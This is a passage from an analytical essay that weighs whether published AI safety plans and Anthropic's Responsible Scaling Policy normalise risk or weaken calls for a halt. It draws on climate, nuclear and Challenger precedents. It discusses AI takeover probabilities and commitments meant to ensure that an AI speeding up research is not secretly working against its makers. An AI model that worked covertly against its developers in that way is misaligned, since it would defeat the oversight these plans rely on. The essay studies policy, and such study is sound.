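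In a 2022 experiment that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo summarise, volunteers played a game about a climate disaster, some as citizens and some as policymakers. The citizens didn't reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers somewhat expected them to. Halt advocates who think that safety plans will make the public complacent might be making the same mistake.

### Do radical demands make moderate ones look reasonable?

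The radical flank effect might make Plan A easier to support if a halt is the radical demand and Plan A the moderate one, though Leicht doubts that the effect works for a pause. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) separated a radical agenda from radical tactics, which usually go together.

In the first experiment, about 1,100 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on farms, and others that it wanted to end all use of animals for food. It either held peaceful demonstrations or blocked traffic and poured blood over delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

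When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group was 5.25, compared with 5.01 otherwise. In a second experiment, on the climate movement, support increased similarly, from 69 to 73 on a different scale. Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations, or half the size of the crowding-out effect in the carbon tax experiments. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda had no clear effect on support for the moderate group, but it reduced support for the group that held it from 4.46, with a moderate agenda, to 2.53.

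MIRI combines a radical agenda with very moderate tactics, such as writing books and drafting treaties. The closest comparison in the animal rights experiment is between two peaceful groups, one with radical aims and one with modest aims. Support for the moderate group was 5.12 after people read about the group with radical aims and 4.90 after they read about the one with modest aims, a difference that may well be due to chance. So the demand for a halt probably does little to make Plan A look reasonable. Simpson and colleagues also note that reading about two groups in quick succession makes people more likely to contrast them, which would exaggerate the effect.

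The experiments can't show whether a moderate group weakens support for a radical one, because everyone rated the first group they read about before hearing about the second. Halt advocates care about this question most, since those who think Plan A would end in takeover would see little benefit in helping it.

A 2024 study of a real campaign, by Markus Ostarek and colleagues, also concerns tactics. The researchers surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. This is a correlation, and more support for Friends of the Earth isn't the same as more support for Just Stop Oil's own demands.

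Gabor Simonovits argued in 2017 that extreme positions make less extreme ones on the same side look centrist, which is the usual explanation of how the Overton window moves. But the window also depends on what people think others will tolerate. Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin tested this before the 2016 US election by asking people in strongly Republican states whether to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. People were less willing when they thought others might find out. That reluctance disappeared when the researchers told them that Donald Trump was almost certain to win their state. Believing that more of their neighbours agreed with them was enough to remove it, without any change in their own views on immigration.

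This fits Leahy and Alfour's account of the window, in which politicians underestimate how many experts want a halt, better than any of the climate research. If the members of Congress who praised Soares's book only in private learned that a halt had more support than they thought, they might speak up. A plan could have the opposite effect if it convinced them that safety experts prefer to continue. But the Trump experiment tested only the effect of news that favoured a stigmatised view, and some of *AI 2040*'s authors openly say that a shutdown might be as good as their plan.

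### Two worries and two remedies

The best-known experiments on crowding out in AI test whether a focus on extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as critics of that focus often say. They don't test whether proposing a milder measure weakens support for a stronger one. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about catastrophic risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

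People who read about existential risk became more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Every group in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

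The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result in support of the general claim in its title. That claim may be right about worries, but a harm-reduction plan and a halt are two remedies for the same worry. In the carbon tax experiments, a green energy nudge reduced support for the tax, but a retirement nudge, which addressed a different problem, did not. Hoes and Gilardi's main results are about how concerned people were, not whether they supported a particular policy, so they give planners little reassurance that proposing harm reduction won't weaken support for a halt.

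Public concern may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open how institutions set their agendas, distribute funding and direct regulators' attention. A funder with a fixed budget has less money for a halt campaign after paying for alignment research, even if its staff are all as worried as before.

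No published experiment seems to have offered people an AI safety plan and then asked whether they still wanted a halt.

### The nearest thing to an official reading a plan

The closest evidence is the survey of policy school alumni, many of whom had worked on policy. They considered a weaker measure before deciding whether to support a stronger one against the same problem. Support for the stronger measure fell by 17 points for carbon and 10 for pensions, though the pensions result could be due to chance.

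The alumni's situation still differs greatly from a real official's. Only about one in seven of the alumni the researchers emailed completed the survey, and their votes had no consequences. A real official would hear from lobbyists, party colleagues and people worried about China before choosing. The alumni also voted on the nudge before they voted on the tax, whereas an official who reads Greenblatt's plans has nothing to vote on. In the experiment that separated reading from voting, which used online volunteers, reading alone had no effect.

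The geoengineering texts are closer in content to a safety plan, because they describe a risky technical response to a danger that people could also reduce at its source. But their readers were members of the public, and the texts were a few paragraphs long and gave no probability that civilisation would be lost. Malhotra and his colleagues questioned government officials, but about plastic packaging.

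## Has expert planning for a dangerous outcome made it more acceptable before?

Survey experiments last a few minutes and the answers have no real consequences, whereas governments and agencies have worked for decades with expert plans that allowed for a dangerous outcome. Critics have often accused such plans of making the danger acceptable. We can't observe how the 1990s would have gone without a climate limit, or the 1960s without Herman Kahn's work on nuclear war, so we can only check whether events went the way the critics predicted and whether something else explains them just as well.

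### How two degrees became the limit

In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to estimate the cost of keeping carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at a reasonable level. He chose the level himself because he knew of nobody who had suggested one. He noted that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. He set the limit at a doubling of carbon dioxide, which scientists at the time expected to cause 0.6 to 2.4°C of warming. He called this method "deeply unsatisfactory" and wasn't certain he had even judged correctly which way carbon dioxide levels should move.

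Two of his other conclusions resemble ideas that critics of climate planning attacked much later. In his model, the cheapest way to stay within the limit was to make no cuts until around 2020, which he thought left plenty of time for research. He also considered a doubling of carbon dioxide reasonable partly because people could remove it from the air if it turned out to be too dangerous.

Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) traces the history of the 2°C limit on global warming. Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute proposed the limit in 1990, but warned that warming beyond 1°C might set off rapid and unpredictable damage to ecosystems. European environment ministers endorsed 2°C in 1996, measuring it from pre-industrial temperatures. World leaders recognised it in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, and countries formally adopted it at Cancun a year later. IDDRI, a French policy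 institute, concluded that the target had no clear origin, and that neither compelling science nor an informed choice by negotiators explained its adoption.

Halt advocates could find support for their worry in this history. The 2°C figure remained in political use without Nordhaus's disclaimer or the Stockholm warning about 1°C. By 2015 the idea that everyone would be safe up to 2°C was common enough for experts to argue against it. UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) summarises discussions under the United Nations climate convention between governments and more than 70 experts. It rejects the idea that 2°C is a "guardrail", because many poor people and some natural systems would still be at very high risk. It recommends treating the limit as a defence line and says less warming would be preferable. EcoEquity's *The 2C warming limit* (2015)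 points out that small island states and the least developed countries had argued for years that 2°C was too high.

But the United States, a big polluter, evidently saw the 2°C limit as a demand rather than as permission to pollute. Its diplomats deleted the limit from a draft G8 statement in 2008, according to Carbon Brief. The limit didn't work as a ceiling either. Experts in the UN dialogue judged that the pledges countries made at Cancun were more consistent with 3°C of warming than 2°C, and emissions grew more between 2000 and 2010 than in any of the previous three decades. Governments were already doing less than the limit required, much as AI companies were already building at high risk before anyone published a harm-reduction plan.

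Then the limit got stricter. UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* records that the Copenhagen Accord had scheduled a review of the goal for 2015. At Cancun, countries agreed that the review would consider 1.5°C. Expectations were low, and Climate Home News' *2C warming goal is a ‘defence line’, governments told* reported that diplomats spoke only of keeping 2°C "within reach" and raising their ambitions later. Yet in December 2015 the Paris Agreement committed countries to stay well below 2°C and to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. The Guardian's *Paris climate deal* (2015) said this would have seemed unthinkable a few months earlier.

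An official limit that many people considered too lax didn't prevent a stricter one. It may have helped, by giving the island states a definite target to criticise and a date for doing so. Better evidence about the damage and the states' own campaigning probably mattered more, and a stricter goal doesn't guarantee stricter action. 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Nobody knows whether a 1°C limit in 1996 would have brought deeper cuts or been ignored by governments.

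### Carbon removal in climate models

Halt advocates have a better precedent in the calculations behind the 2°C limit. Governments rely on integrated assessment models, computer models of the economy, energy and climate that calculate the cheapest way to meet a target. Anderson and Peters (2016) examined 76 model scenarios with a likely chance of keeping warming below 2°C in *The trouble with negative emissions*. To stay below 2°C, the world could then emit another 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and it was emitting about 40 billion a year. Many of the scenarios assumed that people would later remove about as much carbon dioxide from the air as the whole remaining budget.

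Most of this removal would come from growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. In the models, the crops typically took up one to two times the area of India, and in 2016 only one large demonstration plant existed. The models still selected the technology because they assumed perfect knowledge of future technology and gave less weight to future costs. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, for example, $100 spent in fifty years counts as only about $9 today. A model that minimises total cost will therefore delay an expensive emissions cut if it can schedule a removal for later.

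Anderson and Peters argued that relying on future carbon removal "licenses" people to keep burning fossil fuels while appearing to meet the Paris goals. They supported research into carbon removal, but wanted governments to plan emissions cuts as if it would never work on a large scale.

Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) reproduces the argument that followed. Lackner and his co-authors replied that there was no evidence that faith in carbon removal had delayed anything. They wrote that countries fail to cut emissions because each hopes the others will, and that ruling out carbon removal wouldn't change that. They compared the technology to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even if it may not save them. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on carbon removal was more like letting someone jump into a torrent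 and promising to rescue them with a device that nobody had invented. As evidence of delay, they pointed out that fossil fuel use is far lower in scenarios without such technologies.

This evidence of delayed emissions cuts comes from models, so it doesn't show that governments delay cuts. Anderson and Peters also wrote that policymakers, and even many academics, didn't realise how much carbon removal the models assumed, so ministers can't have relaxed because of that assumption.

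They could still have been misled by it, because a scenario described as compatible with 2°C suggests how fast a country needs to cut emissions, and the hidden removals make the necessary cuts seem slower. Stuart-Smith, White and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of states' dependence on carbon dioxide removal*, note that pathways consistent with the Paris goal cut emissions by 34 to 60 percent between 2019 and 2030. One of the main reasons for this range is how much later removal the pathways assume. A government could choose a cut near the bottom of the range and truthfully say that it was following the science.

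McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, think that since 1992, each time governments expressed the climate target in a new way, people promised new technologies that would make it easier to reach.

| Period | How governments and experts framed the target | Technologies expected to help |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable levels of greenhouse gases | Energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power |
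| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at power plants |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A maximum concentration of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture, with early plans for energy crops |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–2012 | A total budget for emissions | Carbon removal, mainly with energy crops |
| Paris, 2015 | A maximum temperature | More kinds of carbon removal |

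Most of these technologies arrived late, on a small scale, or not at all. McLaren and Markusson think the promises nevertheless made existing, gradual policies look adequate and costly measures look less urgent. They don't accuse the scientists of bad faith, and they say the resulting delay may become visible only in hindsight. Their most concrete example is the promise to make new power plants "ready" for carbon capture, which they say helped companies keep building fossil-fuel plants.

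Their history, with examples mainly from Britain, can't show what governments would have done without the promises. Politicians who want to avoid an unpopular measure can usually find a reason, and these governments could have cited jobs or China instead. *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers agree that delay happens in the models but disagree about whether it happens in the real world. Their answers depend largely on whether they study individuals, as the survey experiments on geoengineering did, or political and economic structures. Carton and colleagues prefer to study the structures. Markusson et al., who take the risk of delay seriously, acknowledge that the debate has been mostly abstract and that few studies have examined how delay would happen.

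Countries' pledged removals also fall well short of the most ambitious scenarios for 1.5°C. According to The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal's *The CDR gap* (2026), the pledges add up to 3.6 billion tonnes a year by 2050, 5.2 billion less than in those scenarios. If governments did cut emissions more slowly because they expected removals, the world will have neither those cuts nor the removals meant to replace them.

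Several AI safety plans, including Greenblatt's Plan C, contain a similar promise in their handover of much of the alignment research to AIs, rather than in their risk figures. If the handover works, the world can manage with a far shorter delay. A politician might not realise that this depends on AIs that nobody has built yet. But the planners are much more open about this than the climate modellers were. Anderson and Peters complained that modellers usually reported net emissions, which unintentionally hid the removals, whereas the planners discuss the handover at length and estimate the chance that it ends in takeover.

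Climate researchers have suggested some remedies that AI safety planners could borrow. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, want governments to set separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon, so that nobody can use one to excuse a failure on the other. *Beyond 'doing both'* (2026) criticises the common statement that the world needs to "do both", because it lets people imagine that removal will contribute more than emission cuts. It argues that anyone who promotes removal should say how small its contribution can be and how deep the cuts must still go. The paper doesn't test whether better wording would change policy, and doubts that it would be enough by itself. For AI, separate targets might mean a law that sets how long a company must wait before training a stronger model, however much alignment research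 its AIs have done.

### Planning to survive a nuclear war

Herman Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, which studied strategy for the US Air Force. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he argued that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others and that a country could prepare to survive one. One of his tables listed outcomes from 2 million dead and a year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. He called these outcomes tragic but distinguishable, and thought shelters and evacuation could determine which one occurred. The table of plans in *AI 2040* lends itself to the same kind of comparison, since every row is terrible but some are much less terrible than others.

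Kahn also described his purpose in terms that would suit many AI safety planners. According to WordDisk's encyclopedia entry on *On Thermonuclear War*, he wrote that he wanted to avoid disaster and buy time, without specifying what the time was for.

The mathematician James Newman, reviewing Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in Scientific American in March 1961, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Newman and other critics feared that leaders who learned to sort nuclear wars into better and worse ones would come to find some of them acceptable.

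Kahn's critics had some reason to worry, because he wanted the United States to be able to threaten war credibly in defence of its allies. A president who expects most Americans to survive a war can threaten it more convincingly, and may be more willing to carry out the threat. AI planners have no comparable use for the claim that people would survive a takeover.

Another critic, Shuttleworth, mocked Kahn's reasoning in *Closed System* by pointing out that a nuclear war would kill very few people if everyone had first moved to the moon. The same objection applies to a low estimate of takeover risk that depends on a decade of cooperation between the United States and China. The estimate may be correct, but it won't reassure anyone who thinks the cooperation won't happen.

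Kahn defended himself by arguing that ignorance was more dangerous. In a reply to a critic, also titled *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn (1961) wrote that moral concern had to be well informed to help prevent a catastrophe. Kirkus Reviews thought his next book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), might change the minds of some honest people on the fringes of the movement for a sane nuclear policy. A Harvard Crimson reviewer of the first book predicted instead that anyone who finished it would probably be furious, and that what they were furious about would depend almost entirely on their earlier views.

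The public doesn't seem to have grown comfortable with nuclear war. Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* says that Kahn upset Americans by casually mentioning tens of millions of casualties. Congress voted for President Kennedy's fallout shelter programme in 1961, but Kennedy had asked for the money during the Berlin crisis, which explains the vote better than Kahn's book does. The next year Congress refused most of a much larger request.

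Civil defence became prominent again under President Reagan. In 1982 his administration proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years, mainly on plans to move people out of likely target areas if war seemed close. Thomas K. Jones, a senior Pentagon official, had told the journalist Robert Scheer that "everybody's going to make it" if there were enough shovels, because people could survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth.

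Jones's remarks became a national embarrassment. Doctors' groups argued that hospitals could do almost nothing after a nuclear attack, and many towns and counties refused to take part in the evacuation plans. Cambridge, Massachusetts, told its residents in a pamphlet that their only protection was to prevent a war. Congress gave the programme much less money than Reagan wanted, and the emergency agency dropped the evacuation scheme in the mid-1980s. As many as a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982 as part of the campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons.

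The official plans thus helped the people who wanted to stop the arms race by making a nuclear war easier to picture. But Reagan was also expanding the nuclear arsenal and preparing to station new missiles in Europe, which would have brought out protesters anyway. That no nuclear war followed is poor evidence that Kahn's book was harmless, since either deterrence or luck could explain it.

Newman's fear seems more justified for officials. Jones, at least, talked about surviving a nuclear war as a practical matter of digging. Kahn may not have been the source of this view, because American officials also worried that the Soviet Union was preparing its population to survive. But a way of thinking that horrified the public had become normal for some of the people responsible for nuclear weapons. AI safety plans could similarly leave voters alarmed by a 28 percent risk of takeover while company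 staff get used to it.

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and all seven people on board died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, and that their idea of an acceptable risk had changed over several years. This contradicted the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

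The original design allowed no damage to the O-rings. In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them by about 0.05 inches. They investigated, decided that they understood the problem and went on flying. When more damage appeared in 1984, they calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.09 inches. They also showed in a test that a ring could still seal with slightly more damage than that, which gave them a safety margin for damage the design had never allowed.

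In April 1985 a booster seal eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup seal was also damaged but held. NASA formally restricted launches because of the problem, then waived the restriction before each flight. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. They had seen the worst leakage past a seal after the coldest previous launch, but couldn't prove that cold was the cause. Managers had accepted damaged seals so often that they now wanted proof of danger, and they overruled the engineers.

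Each safe flight made it easier for NASA's managers to accept the risk again, because the success felt like evidence that the risk was small. A reader who sees a 20 percent risk in a published safety plan has had no such experience, which is the main difference between the two cases. NASA's standard also fell gradually, through decisions that each looked reasonable, so no one ever openly proposed lowering it.

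Vaughan's account therefore applies better to AI companies than to people who read about their plans. A company that releases one model after another without a disaster may come to think its precautions are sufficient, even though none of those models could have taken over. It could do this without reading Greenblatt or Hobbhahn. Shlegeris's loss of alarm also fits Vaughan's account better than it fits the fears of Kahn's critics, because it came from his work and not from reading a plan.

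A frank estimate of the risk might even have helped NASA. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers gave figures nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If managers had begun each launch meeting with the engineers' estimate, they might have found it harder to treat damaged seals as routine.

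But written standards can also make this kind of drift easier. NASA engineers recorded each damaged seal as an acceptable risk, and each record became a precedent for accepting the next damaged seal. If a company adopted Hobbhahn's two minimum requirements and then granted itself an exception, that could become a precedent too. Publishing the requirements would at least let outsiders notice the exception, whereas NASA's reviews took place almost entirely among people who already accepted the earlier decisions.

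### How AI safety plans compare

Insiders seem more likely than the public to accept a danger they have planned for. NASA's managers did, and some nuclear officials apparently did too, while plans for surviving a nuclear war made many ordinary Americans angrier. The climate models are harder to classify because any influence they had came through officials who didn't know what the models assumed. Some of the few people who read AI safety plans closely will decide whether to train or release a dangerous model.

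Greenblatt, Hobbhahn and the AI Futures Project have no official standing and much less authority than the people behind the climate limit. Two degrees became influential because European ministers and then nearly every government endorsed it, and the scenarios with carbon removal reached governments through the UN's official scientific panel. Kahn had no such backing, although Reagan's evacuation plans did. If a law or an international agreement adopted one of the AI plans, the climate precedents would become much more relevant, including the encouraging one, in which governments reviewed a weak goal and tightened it.

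But that took a long time. Nineteen years passed between the European ministers' endorsement of 2°C and the Paris Agreement, and six between Copenhagen and Paris. Because warming is gradual, a government that sets too weak a goal can still limit the damage later. NASA redesigned the joint after losing Challenger and flew again in 1988, but nobody would be able to revise an AI safety plan after a takeover.

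Governments would have to correct a weak standard before then. Lifland expects about a year of warning under Plan D of *AI 2040*, which is probably too short for governments to notice that a standard is too weak and negotiate a better one. Under Plan A he expects six years, roughly the time between the Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements. Governments could also write a review date into any AI agreement, as they did at Copenhagen, and consider a halt as one of the options at that review.

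## Have AI companies and lawmakers settled for the standard the plans describe?

Anthropic, whose safety policy other companies have copied, now promises less than Hobbhahn called for in a plan he considered a bare minimum. Recent laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to publish safety policies but apparently let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Halt advocates could say that this is how a low standard spreads, but competition between companies could have had the same effect even without any harm-reduction plans.

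The plans date only from January 2025, so they have had little time to influence anyone. Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) have a longer record, since Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Safety researchers soon began arguing about whether a company's promise to stop under certain conditions would make strict laws easier or harder to get, and several made predictions that can now be checked.

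### What each side expected in 2023

Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards for European and international bodies, criticized the policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In industries such as nuclear power, he wrote, people first set the highest probability of disaster they will accept and then show that the actual risk is lower. American regulators, for instance, want reactors designed so that core damage occurs no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had listed abilities that would make a model dangerous and matching safeguards, but it hadn't said what probability of catastrophe it would accept. When it called an outcome "unlikely", readers couldn't tell whether it meant 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

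Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, and ASL-4 was for more dangerous models, with safeguards that Anthropic would work out later. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction. Some gave estimates above 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent. He thought that, at that level of risk, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name than "responsible scaling."

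Campos wanted companies to state the risk as a number so that the people exposed to it could object. Critics of the harm-reduction plans have nearly the opposite worry, that people who see such a number will get used to it.

Campos also expected companies to push for a weak version of the policies by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and bad for innovation. He thought policymakers would accept it because they would have trouble telling it from a strong version and because it seemed to offer safety without trade-offs. Supporters said that companies would raise their standards over time, but Campos wanted an example of an industry that had done so within five years.

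In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), Oliver Habryka debated the policies with Ryan Greenblatt, who later wrote Plans A to E. Habryka disliked the name because it implied that companies could scale up responsibly and should normally carry on. Greenblatt agreed that it was misleading but thought it mattered less. Habryka worried more that the policy would get critics "off of Anthropic's back" and win over AI safety leaders, and that Anthropic would then never write the important parts. Greenblatt gave about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would publish tests and some specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years if its models hadn't reached ASL-3 by then.

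Others in the dispute pointed to an October 2023 podcast in which Dario Amodei explained the policy. He described building as fast as possible as one extreme and an indefinite pause as the other. He had some sympathy for both, but said the second "extreme position" didn't make much sense to him. Presenting these two extremes made an RSP look like the reasonable middle course.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop responsible scaling policies (RSPs), defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He agreed that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause would reduce the risk further than even very good RSPs. But he thought a pause would have serious drawbacks and be politically difficult, so he didn't want it to be the only option. He expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely, because they would show regulators what companies could do and get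 people used to the idea that AI might need serious precautions. He would have had "significant reservations" about RSPs if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

Christiano largely accepted the critics' view of the danger but disagreed with them about the politics. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, and explained in the comments that this estimate also assumed international regulation. He granted that people could reasonably say a company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction was not being responsible, and that pessimists might still see a risk above 10 percent.

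Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably knows what would justify ending it, and should campaign to write that condition into the policies. He imagined companies adopting the policies first and governments then turning them into law, so that eventually a company that couldn't show its model was safe would have to stop. A supporter of that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause replied that any company pausing on its own would face the same competitive pressure that was driving development, so the limits had to come from outside the companies.

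Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, was also promoting the policies. He wrote that the world would pause at once if it were up to him, but he feared that campaigners would get only a partial pause full of loopholes. He thought people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on conditions for stopping. He admitted that governments might treat the companies' policies as sufficient, but he expected the policies to be only a minimum if the public strongly supported regulation, and better than nothing if it didn't.

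### How Anthropic's promise to stop changed

Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026. The table lists the changes that affected when the company would stop. It draws on the company's record of changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on Williams and Freund's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic said about stopping |
|---|---|---|
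| 1.0 | September 2023 | It would pause or delay if its safeguards fell behind its models, except perhaps in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | It would no longer promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | It dropped the general promise to pause and made promised delays depend on competitors |
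| 3.1 | April 2026 | It might consider pausing in other situations too |

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described Anthropic's policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 removed that promise. Anthropic now says that the combined risk from all developers is what matters. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

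Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a report every three to six months on its models' risks and whether the benefits justify them. It says it will admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger other companies create. If this comparison with other companies plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

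The policy now explicitly allows Anthropic to build systems at a level of risk it considers high. Halt advocates would call this normalization, and they would be partly right, because the company no longer promises to keep the risk acceptable. But that promise was never unconditional, and Anthropic hasn't lowered any safeguard already in place. Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 and led the rewrite, says Anthropic has not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system.

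Habryka's fear about the unwritten parts proved justified. Christiano had specifically praised the requirement that Anthropic publish a definition of ASL-4, and tests for it, before scaling past ASL-3. Anthropic dropped the general rule behind this requirement in March 2025 and began using ASL-3 safeguards two months later. It never fully defined the ASL-4 safeguards, and in its new policy it stopped listing safeguards for future models because it considered such lists too rigid. Greenblatt's 60 percent forecast was never properly tested, because the ASL-3 safeguards were in place before his two years were up.

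### Less than the bare minimum

Hobbhahn's first requirement was that nobody should be able to steal the model's weights. Anthropic promises to maintain its current security, which is meant to stop most thieves but not the best-equipped governments. It also promises ambitious security research projects, but it includes stronger protection, roughly enough to resist state-backed hackers, only in its recommendations for the industry.

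His second requirement was that the first AI to greatly speed up research must not be secretly working against its makers. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. The company plans to test its models' behaviour systematically, monitor its development work and publish what it finds, but it doesn't promise to stop if it can't make the argument.

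Anthropic does promise to delay in two situations. If all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it will match them. It will also delay if it has, or will very soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In that case it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

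The second promise closely resembles Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the leading company spends its lead on alignment. No other official company policy matches a harm-reduction plan as closely. Lifland estimates a 60 percent risk of takeover under the *AI 2040* version of that plan, so a halt advocate could reasonably be alarmed that a leading company's firmest promise resembles it. But if Anthropic had fully adopted even Hobbhahn's two requirements, it would be promising more than it does now.

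### Was the old promise doing any good?

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the earlier policy achieved a good deal when its goals were within reach. It led Anthropic to build much better defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Many teams had to cooperate on this, and he doubts they would have managed it without a written, public goal. This supports Hobbhahn's hope that a short list of requirements could change what a company does.

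The later goals, by contrast, put pressure on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state-backed hackers by then without pausing or doing something almost as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models weren't dangerous enough to cross one, although he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision.

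A serious objection to strict voluntary standards is that if a company must stop when it finds a danger, its staff have a reason not to find one. A halt enforced from outside would avoid part of this problem, because someone outside the company could measure the danger. Outside enforcement also fits the 2023 reply to Hubinger, which said that a company pausing on its own would face the same pressures as before.

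Nobody could tell when a model had crossed the line, either. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused while the risk was this uncertain would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. Campos had argued in 2023 that in risk management, not knowing counts as a failure. By his standard, a company that can't show the risk is low shouldn't continue.

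Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, were at first mostly unhappy with Anthropic's new policy. They thought a real pause would have been a believable sign of danger and might have pushed others to act, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable and then justifying going ahead would do neither. They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything like Anthropic's risk reports.

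Some people had been less sceptical of Anthropic's policy. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), including Habryka's claim that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger had once scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. He later said he had meant only that the policy stated clear limits, not that the limits would never change. By April 2026, traders on a prediction market put the chance that Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause near zero.

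Mowshowitz says that many people worried about extinction saw the policy as a compromise, in which the promise to stop later made it acceptable to continue now. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalls that in 2022 Anthropic employees cited the company's supposed commitment not to push the frontier of AI as a reason for him to worry less, and that the scaling policy later took its place. This is some of the best evidence that a document can make safety researchers more comfortable with continued building. But they were reassured by a promise to stop, which Greenblatt's and Lifland's plans don't contain. Those plans also come with alarming estimates.

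Habryka thinks Anthropic broke its promises, but he doesn't want it to pause merely because it once said it would. He called the old policy unworkable and said dropping it was right, given what the company is trying to do. He would rather Anthropic stopped scaling and campaigned for a pause.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

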